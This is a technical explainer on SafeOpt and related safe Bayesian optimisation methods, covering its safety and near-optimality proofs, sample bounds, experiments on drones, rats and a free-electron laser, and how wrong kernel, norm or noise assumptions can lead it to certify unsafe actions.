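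h ≤ ℓₜ(x′) − L·d(x′, x) ≤ f(x′) − L·d(x′, x) ≤ f(x).

The middle step holds because the interval is valid, and the last because f is Lipschitz continuous. SafeOpt tries only certified actions, so all its trials are safe.

The safety guarantee doesn't depend on ε, t* or which certified action SafeOpt tries. SafeOpt's selection rule matters only for near-optimality. Safe-UCB, the optimistic rule that can get stuck, is equally safe because it certifies actions in the same way.

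### Why SafeOpt eventually finds a near-best action

The proof of near-optimality limits how many times the safe set can grow and how long SafeOpt can run before it either grows the set again or finishes. Sui and colleagues sketched the argument in 2015, and Berkenkamp and colleagues later published the full proof for several constraints. The steps below are for a single function.

**The safe set can grow only a limited number of times.** A valid lower bound is never above the true value, so someone who knew f exactly could also certify any action that SafeOpt certifies. The safe set therefore always stays inside R̄₀(S₀). It never loses an action, and it gains at least one each time it grows. If R̄₀(S₀) contains nine actions and one is the seed, the safe set can grow at most eight times.

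The count uses R̄₀(S₀) instead of the smaller set R̄ε(S₀) because some intervals may become narrower than ε, and SafeOpt can then certify actions that it could not reach with accuracy ε.

**Between growths, the widest interval shrinks.** A wide interval means that a trial is informative. In round j, the width at the chosen action is at most 2√βⱼ σⱼ₋₁(xⱼ), and the trial provides

½ log(1 + σⱼ₋₁²(xⱼ) / σ²)

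units of information about f. The total after t trials cannot exceed γₜ, so SafeOpt can make only a limited number of trials at actions with wide intervals. If the prior variance is at most 1, as Srinivas and colleagues assume, the squared widths at the chosen actions add up to at most C₁βₜγₜ.

This limits the sum over the trials, but the proof needs a limit on every candidate, meaning every expander and potential maximiser. The selection rule supplies it. While the safe set is unchanged, no new candidates appear and no interval widens. Any action that is still a candidate in round t was therefore already one in each earlier round of the stage. SafeOpt chose the widest candidate each time, so all the earlier chosen widths were at least as large as the widest one now. If the stage began in round t₀, it follows that

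wₜ(xₜ) ≤ √(C₁βₜγₜ / (t − t₀)).

For example, if C₁βₜγₜ stayed at 100, the widest candidate interval would be at most 1 after 100 rounds without growth, 0.5 after 400 and 0.1 after 10,000. But β and γ increase with t, so the bound shrinks more slowly.

**Once every candidate interval is at most ε wide, the safe set grows or the search is complete.** Suppose some action in R̄ε(S₀) is still uncertified. Then at least one uncertified action x must be a single step away from the safe set. Otherwise the operator Rε would add nothing to the safe set, which would mean that the safe set already contained the whole closure. So some certified action z satisfies

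f(z) − ε − L·d(z, x) ≥ h.

The upper bound at z is at least f(z), so z might certify x and is therefore an expander. Expanders are candidates, so the interval at z is at most ε wide and its lower bound is at least f(z) − ε. This is high enough to certify x, so the safe set must grow.

For example, suppose h = 0, L = 1, ε = 0.2 and f(z) = 0.7, and x is 0.5 away from z. The upper bound at z is at least 0.7, so z remains an expander as long as x is uncertified. Once the confidence interval at z is no wider than 0.2, the lower bound there is at least 0.5, and SafeOpt certifies x.

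**If the safe set doesn't grow, SafeOpt knows a near-best action.** In that case the safe set contains all of R̄ε(S₀). Let x⁺ be the best action in the safe set. Its upper bound is at least as high as every lower bound, so it is a potential maximiser, and its interval is at most ε wide. SafeOpt returns the action with the highest lower bound, which gives

f(x̂ₜ) ≥ ℓₜ(x̂ₜ) ≥ ℓₜ(x⁺) ≥ f(x⁺) − ε.

The value f(x⁺) is at least the ε-reachable maximum because the safe set contains the whole closure. The guarantee still holds in later rounds because the highest lower bound in the safe set can only rise.

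**Multiplying the two limits gives t\*.** About C₁βγ/ε² rounds without growth in the safe set are enough to shrink every candidate's confidence interval to ε. If the safe set has not grown by the end of such a period, the search is complete. The safe set can grow only a limited number of times, so at most |R̄₀(S₀)| periods can pass before one brings no growth. The theorem allows for one extra period, which the published proof does not need.

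### What the sample bound means

If C₁βγ is still fixed at 100, R̄₀(S₀) contains nine actions and ε is 0.1, then t* is 100 × 10 / 0.01 = 100,000 rounds. With ε = 0.2, it is 25,000. These are upper limits, and a run can finish much sooner.

The factor 1/ε² also appears when averaging noisy measurements, where halving the error takes four times as many samples. The constant C₁ grows with the noise, from about 1.7 at a noise variance of 0.01 to about 11.5 at a variance of 1. But more noise also reduces γ, because each trial provides less information.

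The factor |R̄₀(S₀)| + 1 comes from a pessimistic count in which the safe set grows by one action at a time, with a full period of trials before each growth, as if SafeOpt had learned nothing earlier. In practice, one good result can certify many actions as safe, and the GP keeps using all the old data. The factor also depends on the grid. Replacing a 50 × 50 grid of actions with a 100 × 100 grid roughly quadruples the factor, although the region and the function are the same. The aggressive variant can leave R̄₀(S₀), so the only available limit on its number of growths is the size of the whole action set, |D|, which replaces this factor.

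The information gain γ grows more slowly when the actions are closely related. Suppose the prior variance is 1 and the noise variance is 0.25. One trial of an action then provides 0.80 units of information. Ten trials of the same action provide only 1.86 units, because much of the information in each trial overlaps with earlier ones, while ten trials of ten unrelated actions provide 8.05. Under a smooth kernel, trying neighbouring actions is almost like repeating one action, so γ grows slowly. If SafeOpt measures reward and safety separately, each round produces several measurements, and Berkenkamp and colleagues replace γₜ with the larger information gain from all of them.

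Both β and γ depend on t*, so the bound defines t* only implicitly. Halving ε requires t*/(βγ) to be four times as large. Because βγ also grows with t*, t* itself must increase by more than a factor of four. With the theorem's choice of β, βγ grows roughly like γ², apart from logarithmic factors.

How fast γ grows depends on the kernel. In *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits*, Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny (2020) derived bounds for the two most popular types. For the squared exponential kernel, which describes very smooth functions, γ grows like a power of log t. For the Matérn kernels, which allow rougher functions, it grows at most like t^(d/(2ν+d)), ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of parameters and ν controls the smoothness. The table applies these rates to the sample bound for a fixed kernel and parameter range, again ignoring logarithmic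 factors.

| Kernel | Number of parameters | Growth of γ | t* when ε is halved | t* when the reachable set doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | Any fixed number | Logarithmic | 4 times | 2 times |
| Matérn, ν = 5/2 | 1 | t^(1/6) | 8 times | 2.8 times |
| Matérn, ν = 5/2 | 2 | t^(2/7) | 25 times | 5 times |
| Matérn, ν = 5/2 | 3 | t^(3/8) | 256 times | 16 times |
| Matérn, ν = 5/2 | 4 | t^(4/9) | 262,144 times | 512 times |

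With five parameters, γ may grow like √t, so βγ may grow as fast as t, which is too fast to guarantee a finite t*. If the action set D is finite, t* is still finite, because γₜ is then at most about |D| log(t|D|), which grows more slowly than any positive power of t. The factors in the table therefore return to about 4 and 2 for very long runs. But the bound on βγ then contains a factor of |D|², which makes t* enormous for a fine grid.

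The bounds on γ available in 2015 were weaker. For the Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2 and two parameters, the bound by Srinivas and colleagues allowed γ to grow like t^(6/11). This is faster than √t, so the bound would not have given a finite t* without the limit for finite sets. Vakili and colleagues later improved the rate to t^(2/7), which strengthened SafeOpt's guarantee without any change to the algorithm.

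For other choices of β, whether t* is finite needs a separate check. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* computes its confidence multiplier, the counterpart of √β, from simulated noise. A finite t* requires this multiplier to grow no faster than √t. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, who developed the method, observed slow enough growth in one simulated robot task but did not prove it in general, and they note that some noise distributions would violate the condition. They also criticise the common practice of fixing the multiplier at a constant, which makes the theoretical guarantees much less useful in practice.

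A user cannot calculate t* exactly before the experiment because the size of R̄₀(S₀) depends on the unknown function. Replacing that size with |D| gives a larger but still valid value.

### What SafeOpt does not guarantee

The theorem's guarantee is relative to the best action in R̄ε(S₀), which can be much worse than the best safe action in D. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) describes this as a drawback of letting SafeOpt start from a seed set of any size. The alternative in that paper requires a larger seed set, which for linear constraints must grow in proportion to the number of dimensions. *GoSafeOpt*, later work by Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, searches for a global optimum in dynamical systems.

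SafeOpt does not guarantee low cumulative regret. It only has to keep each trial's value at f(xₜ) ≥ h, so it may spend many rounds on actions just above the threshold. If the best reachable action has a value of 1 and h is 0, the theorem allows a loss of almost 1 in each of the first t* rounds. A user who then always plays the returned action can still lose up to ε per round compared with the ε-reachable maximum. With ε = 0.1, that is a total loss of up to 1,000 over 10,000 further rounds.

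Finally, the safety guarantee depends on the assumptions being true, so Fiedler and colleagues make it conditional on the user setting the algorithm's parameters correctly. If L or B is too small, or the noise is larger than assumed, SafeOpt may certify an unsafe action, and the theorem offers no weaker guarantee for such cases. Even with correct assumptions, a fraction δ of runs may include unsafe trials, which is one run in 20 when δ = 0.05. The theorem does not limit how many unsafe trials these runs contain or how far those trials fall below h.

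## How has SafeOpt performed in experiments and on real machines?

SafeOpt has worked well on small problems. In tests on random functions and recorded data, it almost never tried an unsafe action, and it tuned the flight controller of a quadrotor drone in 30 short flights without violating a safety constraint. However, it uses some trials to explore parts of the safe set that don't help it find the best action, and the original algorithm is hard to run with more than about three parameters.

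### Random functions, films and spinal stimulation

Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with GP-UCB, which ignores safety, and with Safe-UCB, which applies GP-UCB's rule only to actions certified as safe. SafeOpt and Safe-UCB certify actions in the same way, so any difference in their results comes from how they choose among the certified actions.

| | Random functions | Film recommendations | Spinal stimulation in rats |
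|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 2,500 points on a 50 × 50 grid | Films that the user had rated | Electrode configurations |
| Reward | Function value | Rating from 1 to 5 | Activity of leg muscles |
| Kernel | Squared exponential | Linear | Squared exponential |
| Trials per run | 100 | 300 | 300 |

The first test used 100 random functions drawn from a GP, with 100 random safe seeds for each, giving 10,000 runs per safe method. The algorithms used the same GP as their prior, so conditions were ideal. The measure was the gap between the best reachable value and the best value tried so far.

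SafeOpt had a smaller gap on average than Safe-UCB. Safe-UCB sometimes got stuck at a local optimum, as in the earlier example with actions A, B and C. The actions it passed over were at the edge of the safe set, with values only slightly above the threshold. Both methods very rarely sampled values below the threshold. The theorem's guarantee of near-optimality would not yet apply with only 100 trials, so SafeOpt's advantage here is an empirical finding.

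GP-UCB's gap became negative because it could cross unsafe regions and find actions better than any SafeOpt could reach, such as action 3 in the seven-action example. In doing so, it made a number of unsafe trials.

The film test used the MovieLens data set, which contains ratings of 1,682 films by 943 people. A recommendation counted as unsafe if its rating fell below the mean of all ratings. The researchers learned 20 features of each film from a training group of users and modelled a new user's rating as a linear function of these features. The result of each trial was the recorded rating.

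One user's seed set contained only *Return of the Jedi*, which the user had rated 5. SafeOpt then recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, which all scored above the threshold, as did Safe-UCB's first four choices. GP-UCB explored more widely, and its fourth choice, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, scored below the threshold. Across all users, GP-UCB violated the constraint much sooner than the two safe methods, which violated it very rarely. All three methods soon found a film with the top available rating, so reward did not distinguish them.

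The third test used recorded muscle responses of rats with spinal cord injuries. The data covered 351 stimulations with 126 configurations, each described by four numbers giving the electrode positions. GP-UCB again broke the constraint quickly, while SafeOpt and Safe-UCB safely explored a large part of the reachable set. The two safe methods produced very similar average responses.

SafeOpt's selection rule therefore made a clear difference only on the random functions. On the films, it reached a slightly larger set than Safe-UCB. This is probably because Safe-UCB fails only when it has to go through low-reward actions to reach a better region, which may rarely be necessary in the two real data sets. The stimulation test was also easier than treating a new patient would be, because the researchers had already fitted the kernel to the rats' responses.

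### Changes for robotics

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, were the first to run SafeOpt on a real robot. They removed the Lipschitz constant, which is hard to choose and partly redundant, since the kernel already describes how smooth the function is. Their version certifies an action x if the GP's own lower bound at x reaches the threshold:

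μₜ₋₁(x) − 2σₜ₋₁(x) ≥ h.

The definition of an expander then has to change too. For each candidate, the algorithm adds to the GP a hypothetical noise-free result equal to the candidate's upper bound, then checks whether any uncertified action would pass the safety test.

Suppose h is 0. Certified action A has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so its upper bound is 1.4. Action B has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so its lower bound is −0.2 and it fails the safety test. If the values at A and B have a correlation of 0.9, an imaginary result of 1.4 at A would raise B's mean to 1.32 and cut its standard deviation to about 0.17. B's lower bound would then be about 0.97, which is above h, so A is an expander.

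Checking whether an action is an expander is slow, but the algorithm only needs the candidate with the widest interval, so it can skip every action whose interval is narrower than the widest potential maximiser's. It checks the rest from widest to narrowest and stops at the first expander.

Berkenkamp and colleagues' longer study, *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, proves that certifying actions by the lower bound alone remains safe with high probability if the confidence multiplier is large enough. It does not prove that this version explores the whole reachable set. The fixed multiplier of 2 also weakens the safety guarantee, because it roughly limits the risk of each trial rather than the risk of the whole run. According to the GP, an action that only just passes the test has about a 2.3% chance of being unsafe. If all 30 trials in a run were this borderline and their errors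 were independent, the run would have only about a 50% chance of avoiding violations. Trials well inside the safe set are much less risky.

The same study introduced SafeOpt-MC ("multiple constraints"), the version with separate reward and safety functions. It treats them as one function F(x, i), where F(x, 0) is the reward and F(x, 1), F(x, 2) and so on are the constraints. A single GP can then model all of them and their correlations, so measuring one constraint can also reduce the uncertainty about another. SafeOpt-MC uses only the reward to determine the potential maximisers and only the constraints to determine the expanders.

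SafeOpt-MC can also take account of a context, meaning a condition that affects the results but that the algorithm does not choose, such as the weather or the charge of a battery. The kernel becomes a product,

k((x, z), (x′, z′)) = k₁(x, x′) · k₂(z, z′),

where z and z′ are contexts. If two controller settings have a correlation of 0.9 in the same context, and one setting has a correlation of 0.8 between two contexts, the correlation across both differences is 0.72. Results from one context therefore help to certify actions in a similar one. The safety guarantee requires at least one certified action in every context that occurs. If there is none, the algorithm has to stop and ask an expert.

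### Tuning a quadrotor

The experiments used a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, with overhead cameras to measure its motion. Each run tuned two parameters.

| Task | Safety constraints | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Move 1 m, linear controller | Performance not much worse than at the start | 30 trials, no violation |
| Move 1 m, nonlinear controller | Tracking performance only | Serious crash |
| Move 1 m, nonlinear controller | Tracking performance and angular velocity | No violation |
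| Fly a circle at 1 m/s | Tracking error and angular velocity | No violation |
| Fly the circle faster | Tracking error and angular velocity | Safe up to 1.8 m/s |

In the first task, the quadrotor had to move one metre to a new position, and each trial lasted five seconds. The range of settings deliberately included some that were certain to cause a crash. The initial controller was stable but performed poorly. Berkenkamp and colleagues had to set the safety threshold below this controller's performance, because the algorithm would otherwise have had no margin for certifying neighbouring settings as safe.

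The 30 trials amount to two and a half minutes of measured flight and cover 0.3% of the 10,000 settings on the grid. SafeOpt stayed close to the initial setting for the first few trials, then spread out to enlarge the safe set, and finally concentrated on the best region. The tuned controller moved the quadrotor to its target quickly and smoothly. The paper shows this gain in plots of the flight paths but gives no percentage. It also notes that ordinary GP-UCB would have started with an unstable controller, because the model's uncertainty was greatest there.

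The crash in the second task shows how much safety depends on the choice of constraint. The nonlinear controller had two parameters, a time constant and a damping ratio. A shorter time constant makes the quadrotor react more aggressively. Berkenkamp and colleagues first defined safety by the tracking error alone. SafeOpt-MC kept exploring shorter time constants, down to 0.3, where the controller amplified measurement noise and the quadrotor crashed. Performance drops abruptly at the point where the quadrotor crashes, so there was no gradual rise in tracking error beforehand.

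Limiting the angular velocity to 0.5 radians per second solved this problem. The limit left little margin, because the manoeuvre is difficult to fly at less than 0.4 radians per second. SafeOpt-MC then explored higher damping ratios, which allowed a slightly shorter time constant without exceeding the limit.

In the circle task, the quadrotor followed a point moving around a circle of one-metre radius. The initial controller reacted too slowly, so the quadrotor lagged behind and flew a smaller circle. After tuning, it followed the path much more closely. The researchers then treated speed as a context. They repeatedly chose the highest speed at which they could already use the GP to certify a setting as safe, and continued optimising from there. The best settings became less aggressive as the speed rose, because the quadrotor was reaching the limits of its motors. Above 1.8 m/s, no setting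 kept the tracking error within its limit of 0.2 metres.

In these flights, SafeOpt worked with few trials and little computing power; a laptop chose each setting in less than a second. The researchers did not test any other safe method in flight, so these results don't show whether SafeOpt needs fewer trials than the alternatives.

### GoOSE: expanding only towards useful actions

Turchetta and colleagues criticise SafeOpt for running unnecessary trials at the edge of the safe set. This waste grows with the number of parameters, because the edge then contains more actions. To avoid it, they developed GoOSE ("goal-oriented safe exploration"), an add-on that makes an unsafe optimiser, such as GP-UCB, safe.

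GoOSE keeps two sets. The pessimistic set corresponds to SafeOpt's certified safe set. The optimistic set also contains actions that might still prove safe, given the upper bounds and a tolerance ε. The optimiser suggests an action from the optimistic set. If the action is already in the pessimistic set, GoOSE tries it at once. Otherwise, GoOSE tests certified actions that could help certify the suggestion, starting with the most relevant. This continues until the suggested action is certified safe or drops out of the optimistic set. If it drops out, the optimiser has to suggest another action.

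GoOSE never explores parts of the edge that are irrelevant to the optimiser's search. The tolerance saves further trials. At step 4 of the seven-action example, the upper bound of action 1 was 0.6, and SafeOpt kept testing that action because doing so might have certified action 1.5. GoOSE subtracts the tolerance of 0.16 first, which gives 0.6 − 0.16 − 0.5 = −0.06. The same calculation for action 0.5 also gives −0.06, and action 0 is too far away. GoOSE would therefore have ruled out action 1.5 immediately and skipped the remaining trials of action 1.

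In simulations on functions drawn from a GP, GoOSE with GP-UCB had a lower average regret per trial than both SafeOpt and StageOpt, a variant that finishes expanding the safe set before it optimises. The advantage was larger with two parameters than with one. This measure favours GoOSE, because SafeOpt is not designed to minimise average regret.

In a second test, which measured the number of samples directly, a simulated agent had to find a safe path across a grid. GoOSE needed 2.5 times fewer samples than an earlier method that adapts SafeOpt to moving agents. On maps of Mars, where the agent had to avoid steep ground, GoOSE needed 30% as many samples as the earlier method. In the worst case GoOSE may still have to explore the entire reachable set, so its theoretical sample bound is similar to SafeOpt's.

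### Searching along one line at a time

SafeOpt computes its sets on a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of parameters. With 50 values per parameter, two parameters give 2,500 actions, but 40 parameters give about 9 × 10⁶⁷. Kirschner and colleagues avoid this with SafeLineBO, which searches one line at a time. It draws a line through the best action found so far, runs SafeOpt along it, and then draws another line through the new best action. With 50 points per line, SafeOpt considers only 50 actions at a time, however many parameters there are. All the lines share one GP, so results from earlier lines remain useful.

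The researchers tried the method on the Swiss free-electron laser, which produces short X-ray pulses. Operators regularly have to retune it, which takes time away from research. The researchers wanted to raise the pulse energy without letting it fall below a minimum. After 600 steps, or about 15 minutes, the energy was higher than at the operators' previous setting, and the safe version had kept it from falling below the minimum. One run without the safe solver successfully tuned 40 parameters. The laser also has a limit on electron losses, but the researchers could not include it because the monitoring system was unavailable.

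SafeLineBO's simpler search can miss actions that SafeOpt would reach. Suppose the safe set is U-shaped, with the seed at the top of one arm and the best action at the top of the other. The straight line between them passes through unsafe actions. SafeOpt could follow the U around, whereas the line search may stop at a local optimum in the first arm.

Global search in high dimensions is also still difficult with this method. For the version without safety constraints, Kirschner and colleagues proved that, apart from the error of the individual line searches, the error after K random lines shrinks at least as fast as K^(−2/(d−1)), where d is the number of dimensions that affect the result. Halving this bound takes 4 times as many lines if d is 5, but 1,024 times as many if d is 21. Convergence is much faster once the search is close to a local optimum.

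### Measuring what a trial reveals about safety

SafeOpt's rule favours actions with wide confidence intervals, on the assumption that trying them is the most informative. This assumption can fail if some measurements are much noisier than others. Suppose the values of two actions both have a standard deviation of 0.5, but the noise variance is 0.01 for the first and 4 for the second. By the formula from the previous section, a trial of the first action provides 1.63 units of information about its value, and a trial of the second only 0.03. SafeOpt's rule ranks the two actions equally because their intervals are equally wide.

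*Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024) calculates the information directly. Its method estimates how much a trial of a certified action x would reveal about whether another action z is safe, and looks for the pair with the highest value. This favours choices of z whose safety is still in doubt, because there is little left to learn about an action whose safety is almost certain. The method doesn't need a set of expanders, a Lipschitz constant or a grid.

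To find the best action as well, the researchers combine this criterion with max-value entropy search, an existing criterion that measures how much a trial would reveal about the highest reward. They prove that the combined method stays safe with high probability and learns the value of the best reachable action to any desired precision. They report that it used data more efficiently than existing methods in their experiments.

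### Uses and variants in 2025 and 2026

*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* reviewed 110 studies, published up to 2025, that tuned controllers on real hardware. Only 16 used safe exploration, with SafeOpt or a related method, while 57 used Bayesian optimisation without any extension. The table sorts the safe studies by application, using the review's lists. A few studies appear in more than one field.

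| Field | Studies | With safe exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory demonstrators | 26 | 6 |
| Industrial and process control | 11 | 5 |
| Walking and other locomotion | 28 | 2 |
| Robot manipulation | 17 | 1 |
| Automotive | 5 | 1 |
| Medical | 17 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 1 |

Industry has the highest share, which makes sense because a bad setting can damage expensive equipment. The absence of medical studies is more surprising, since spinal stimulation was one of SafeOpt's original purposes. But the review mainly searched control and robotics journals and conferences, so it may have missed clinical work.

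Three of the 16 studies date from 2025. They tuned high-precision motion systems for the semiconductor industry, a miniature racing car and a permanent-magnet synchronous motor. The semiconductor study also allowed for changes in the machine over time, since wear can make an old setting unsuitable. Such combinations of extensions are still rare, and most of the reviewed studies that go beyond the basic method add only one.

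Most hardware studies also tune fewer than ten parameters. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a broader survey, gives the usual range as a few to several tens, and lists safety during tuning and larger numbers of parameters as important research directions.

Several recent variants, including the methods of Baumann and colleagues and of Tokmak, Schön and Baumann described earlier, keep SafeOpt's basic sets but compute the confidence intervals differently. It is hard to say which works best in practice because researchers usually test their methods on separate case studies. The 2026 review therefore includes a small set of shared test problems, with 34 versions of two standard control tasks. Its guidelines so far focus on optimisation without safety constraints. According to the review, comparisons of safe methods need further measures, such as the number of violations.

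## When can SafeOpt's safety guarantee fail?

SafeOpt's safety guarantee holds only if the kernel, norm bound, Lipschitz constant and noise model are correct, and the software uses confidence intervals as wide as the theorem requires. Most implementations have used much narrower intervals, and the norm bound is very hard to check before the first trial. In simulations by Fiedler and colleagues, either narrow intervals or an incorrect norm bound could make more than a tenth of the runs on a single function unsafe.

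### How a wrong assumption certifies an unsafe action

An unsafe action can pass SafeOpt's safety test only if the lower bound at the already certified action used in the test is above that action's true value, or if the Lipschitz constant is too small. A wrong kernel, norm bound or noise model can make the lower bound too high.

The kernel determines how much a result at one action affects the estimates for nearby actions. The effect of an error is easiest to see in the Lipschitz-free variant, which certifies an action as safe when its own lower bound is at least the threshold h. Suppose h is 0, the prior variance is 1, the noise variance is 0.01, and a trial of action P returns 1. Action Q is 0.8 away. The kernel is squared exponential, with a length scale that sets the distance over which values stay closely related. If the length scale is set to 2, P and Q have a correlation of 0.92,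 and Q's lower bound, two standard deviations below the mean, is 0.12, so the algorithm accepts Q. If the correct length scale is 0.5, the correlation is only 0.28 and the lower bound is −1.65, so the algorithm should not have accepted Q.

Many Bayesian optimisation programs re-estimate the length scale as data arrive. This may not prevent the error, because the first safe trials all lie close to the seed, where the function may be smoother than elsewhere.

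The norm bound B affects the width of the confidence intervals, and a value that is too small cannot be detected from the data. Suppose a function has a bump of height 1 at a tried action and a dip of depth 3 at a distant, untried one. With a prior variance of 1, the bump alone has a norm of 1, while the two together have a norm of √(1 + 9), or about 3.2. The result at the tried action is the same with or without the dip. At the distant action, the GP has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the noise is negligible, the multiplier on the standard deviation is about B, so B = 1 gives a lower bound of −1. With a safety threshold of −2, the Lipschitz-free variant would certify the distant action as safe, although its true value is −3. It would not certify the action with B = 3.2, which gives a lower bound of about −3.2.

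A Lipschitz constant L that is too small makes SafeOpt extrapolate too far. If the lower bound at a tried action is 0.6, the safety threshold h is 0 and L is set to 1, SafeOpt certifies every action within a distance of 0.6 as safe. If L should have been 2, an action 0.5 away could have a value of −0.4. Control problems can contain very steep drops. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system whose distance from its target is multiplied by a constant a at each step. With a = 0.9999, a distance of 1 shrinks to about 0.00005 after 100,000 steps. With a = 1.0001, it grows to about 22,000.

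If SafeOpt's noise model underestimates the noise, a single result that is too high can make it certify unsafe actions. Suppose a certified action has a true value of 0.05, just above a threshold of 0, and a trial returns 0.75. If the GP has a prior variance of 1 and assumes noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the lower bound is about 0.54. With L = 1, SafeOpt then certifies every action within a distance of 0.54, although the true value justifies only 0.05. If the noise actually had a standard deviation of 0.5, about 8% of trials would overstate the value by 0.7 or more. Later trials cannot lower the bound, because SafeOpt intersects each confidence interval with all the earlier ones.

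### The size of the confidence multiplier

The original theorem requires intervals that extend √β standard deviations on each side of the mean, with β = 2B + 300γ log³(t/δ). Take B = 1, γ = 5, t = 100 and δ = 0.05. Then log(t/δ) is log 2,000, or 7.60, and its cube is about 439. This gives

β ≈ 2 + 300 × 5 × 439 ≈ 660,000,

so the intervals extend about 810 standard deviations each way.

Such intervals make exploration almost impossible. Suppose the mean at the seed is 1 above the threshold and the noise variance is 0.01. SafeOpt can certify a neighbour only after the standard deviation at the seed has fallen below 1/810. If SafeOpt tried only the seed, this would take about 6,600 trials, even if β stopped growing. If the intervals used a multiplier of 2 instead, one trial would be enough.

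Implementations therefore use a small constant as the multiplier. Fiedler and colleagues list published work that uses 2, 3 or 4, and they knew of no earlier implementation that used the theoretical value. They infer from the description of the 2015 experiments that Sui and colleagues also used a rule of thumb.

Using a constant removes the theorem's guarantee altogether. Even the limit on the risk of each single trial holds only if f is a random draw from the GP. SafeOpt's theorem is about a fixed function, which can lie much further from the mean even when there is no noise. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, state the limit for noise-free data. The error at x is at most

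σ(x) √(‖f‖² − ‖s‖²),

where σ(x) is, up to notation, the GP's standard deviation and s is the function of smallest norm that passes through all the data. If f has a norm of 10 and s has a norm of 6, the error can reach eight standard deviations.

A user could try to find a good constant by experiment, but some of those experiments might be unsafe.

Tighter confidence bounds have closed most of the gap. Fiedler and colleagues use the multiplier

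B + (R/σ) √(2I + 2 log(1/δ)),

where B now limits the norm itself, R describes the size of the noise, σ² is the noise variance in the GP, and I is the information that the trials so far have provided. The software can calculate I from the covariance matrix of the tried actions, so it does not need the theoretical maximum γ. With R = σ, I = 5 and the other values as before, the multiplier is 1 + √(10 + 6.0), or about 5. The bound follows from results in a doctoral thesis by Abbasi-Yadkori, published in 2012, three years before SafeOpt.

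SafeOpt with this multiplier, which Fiedler and colleagues call Real-β-SafeOpt, keeps the theoretical guarantees and is practical to run. In a later summary, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) describe intervals from a closely related bound as only slightly wider than those from common rules of thumb. But how much wider depends on the norm. In the example, increasing B from 1 to 10 raises the multiplier from 5 to 14.

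### Measured violation rates

Fiedler and colleagues first tested the intervals without running SafeOpt. They generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 under a squared exponential kernel, and 10,000 noisy data sets of 100 points for each function. They then fitted a GP with the correct kernel to each data set. With a multiplier of 2, the intervals missed the function somewhere for 27% of the data sets on average. The rate differed greatly between functions, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points. The data came from only a quarter of the range, so some of these errors may have been in places SafeOpt would never have reached.

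The researchers then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a single function, starting from random safe actions. With a multiplier of 2, 2,862 runs included an unsafe trial. With the tighter bounds, the correct norm of 10 and δ = 0.01, no runs did. Lowering the assumed norm to 2.5 while keeping the same confidence bounds produced 1,338 unsafe runs. Valid confidence bounds therefore do not protect a user who underestimates the norm.

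The table extends the comparison to 100 functions, again with 10,000 runs each. Final performance is the value of the action that the model predicts is best, on a scale from 0% at the safety threshold to 100% at the function's maximum. The last row shows LoSBO, the researchers' alternative to SafeOpt, which the next part of this section explains.

| Method | Runs that never started exploring | Unsafe runs, all functions | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
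|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, multiplier 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 20 | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

The column for the worst function matters most, because SafeOpt's theorem guarantees a violation rate of at most δ for every function that meets its assumptions. A user also has only one function and cannot know whether it is a difficult one. With a norm bound of 2.5, the average rate of 0.859% is below the permitted 1%, but one function had a rate of 13.38%.

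With the correct norm, SafeOpt had no unsafe runs in a million, although δ allowed up to 10,000. The bounds are therefore still cautious, and because of this almost a third of the runs never started exploring. Doubling the norm bound raised that share to more than two thirds, so choosing a very large bound to be safe is not practical.

Errors in the kernel also caused violations. When the GP's length scale was four times too long, Fiedler and colleagues report unsafe trials in 12.57% of all runs, but in only 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. These figures contradict each other, since the worst function's violation rate cannot be lower than the average. Either figure implies that at least one function had a violation rate above 9%. Using a squared exponential kernel for functions generated with a rougher Matérn kernel made almost no difference to performance when the length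 scale was correct.

The functions in these tests were artificial, so the percentages do not predict how often SafeOpt would fail on a real machine. Many hardware studies have used a constant multiplier successfully. But a successful run does not show that the intervals were valid, because the run may have stayed well inside the safe set.

### Why users cannot simply look up the norm

Mathematicians understand the RKHS norm well and have several exact formulas for it. For many kernels, it measures a kind of energy that gives more weight to rapid variation. However, it is hard to turn practical knowledge into a numerical bound on the norm. An engineer may know that a motor responds smoothly or that its error rarely exceeds two degrees, but neither fact implies that the norm is below 10. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known formulas and found no way to derive an upper bound from realistic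 knowledge in any non-trivial case.

SafeOpt needs to know the value of the norm to calculate its confidence intervals, whereas many other kernel methods only need the norm to be finite.

### LoSBO: safety from a Lipschitz constant and a noise limit

Fiedler and colleagues responded with Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, or LoSBO, which removes the GP from the safety test. After a trial of action x′ returns the result y, LoSBO certifies every action x for which

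y − E − L·d(x′, x) ≥ h,

where E is a known limit on the size of the noise. For example, if y = 0.9, E = 0.1, L = 1 and h = 0, LoSBO certifies everything within 0.8.

The noise is at most E, so the true value at x′ is at least y − E. The value at x is at most L·d(x′, x) lower, so it is at least h. If L and E are correct, every trial is safe with certainty, whereas SafeOpt's theorem allows a failure probability of δ.

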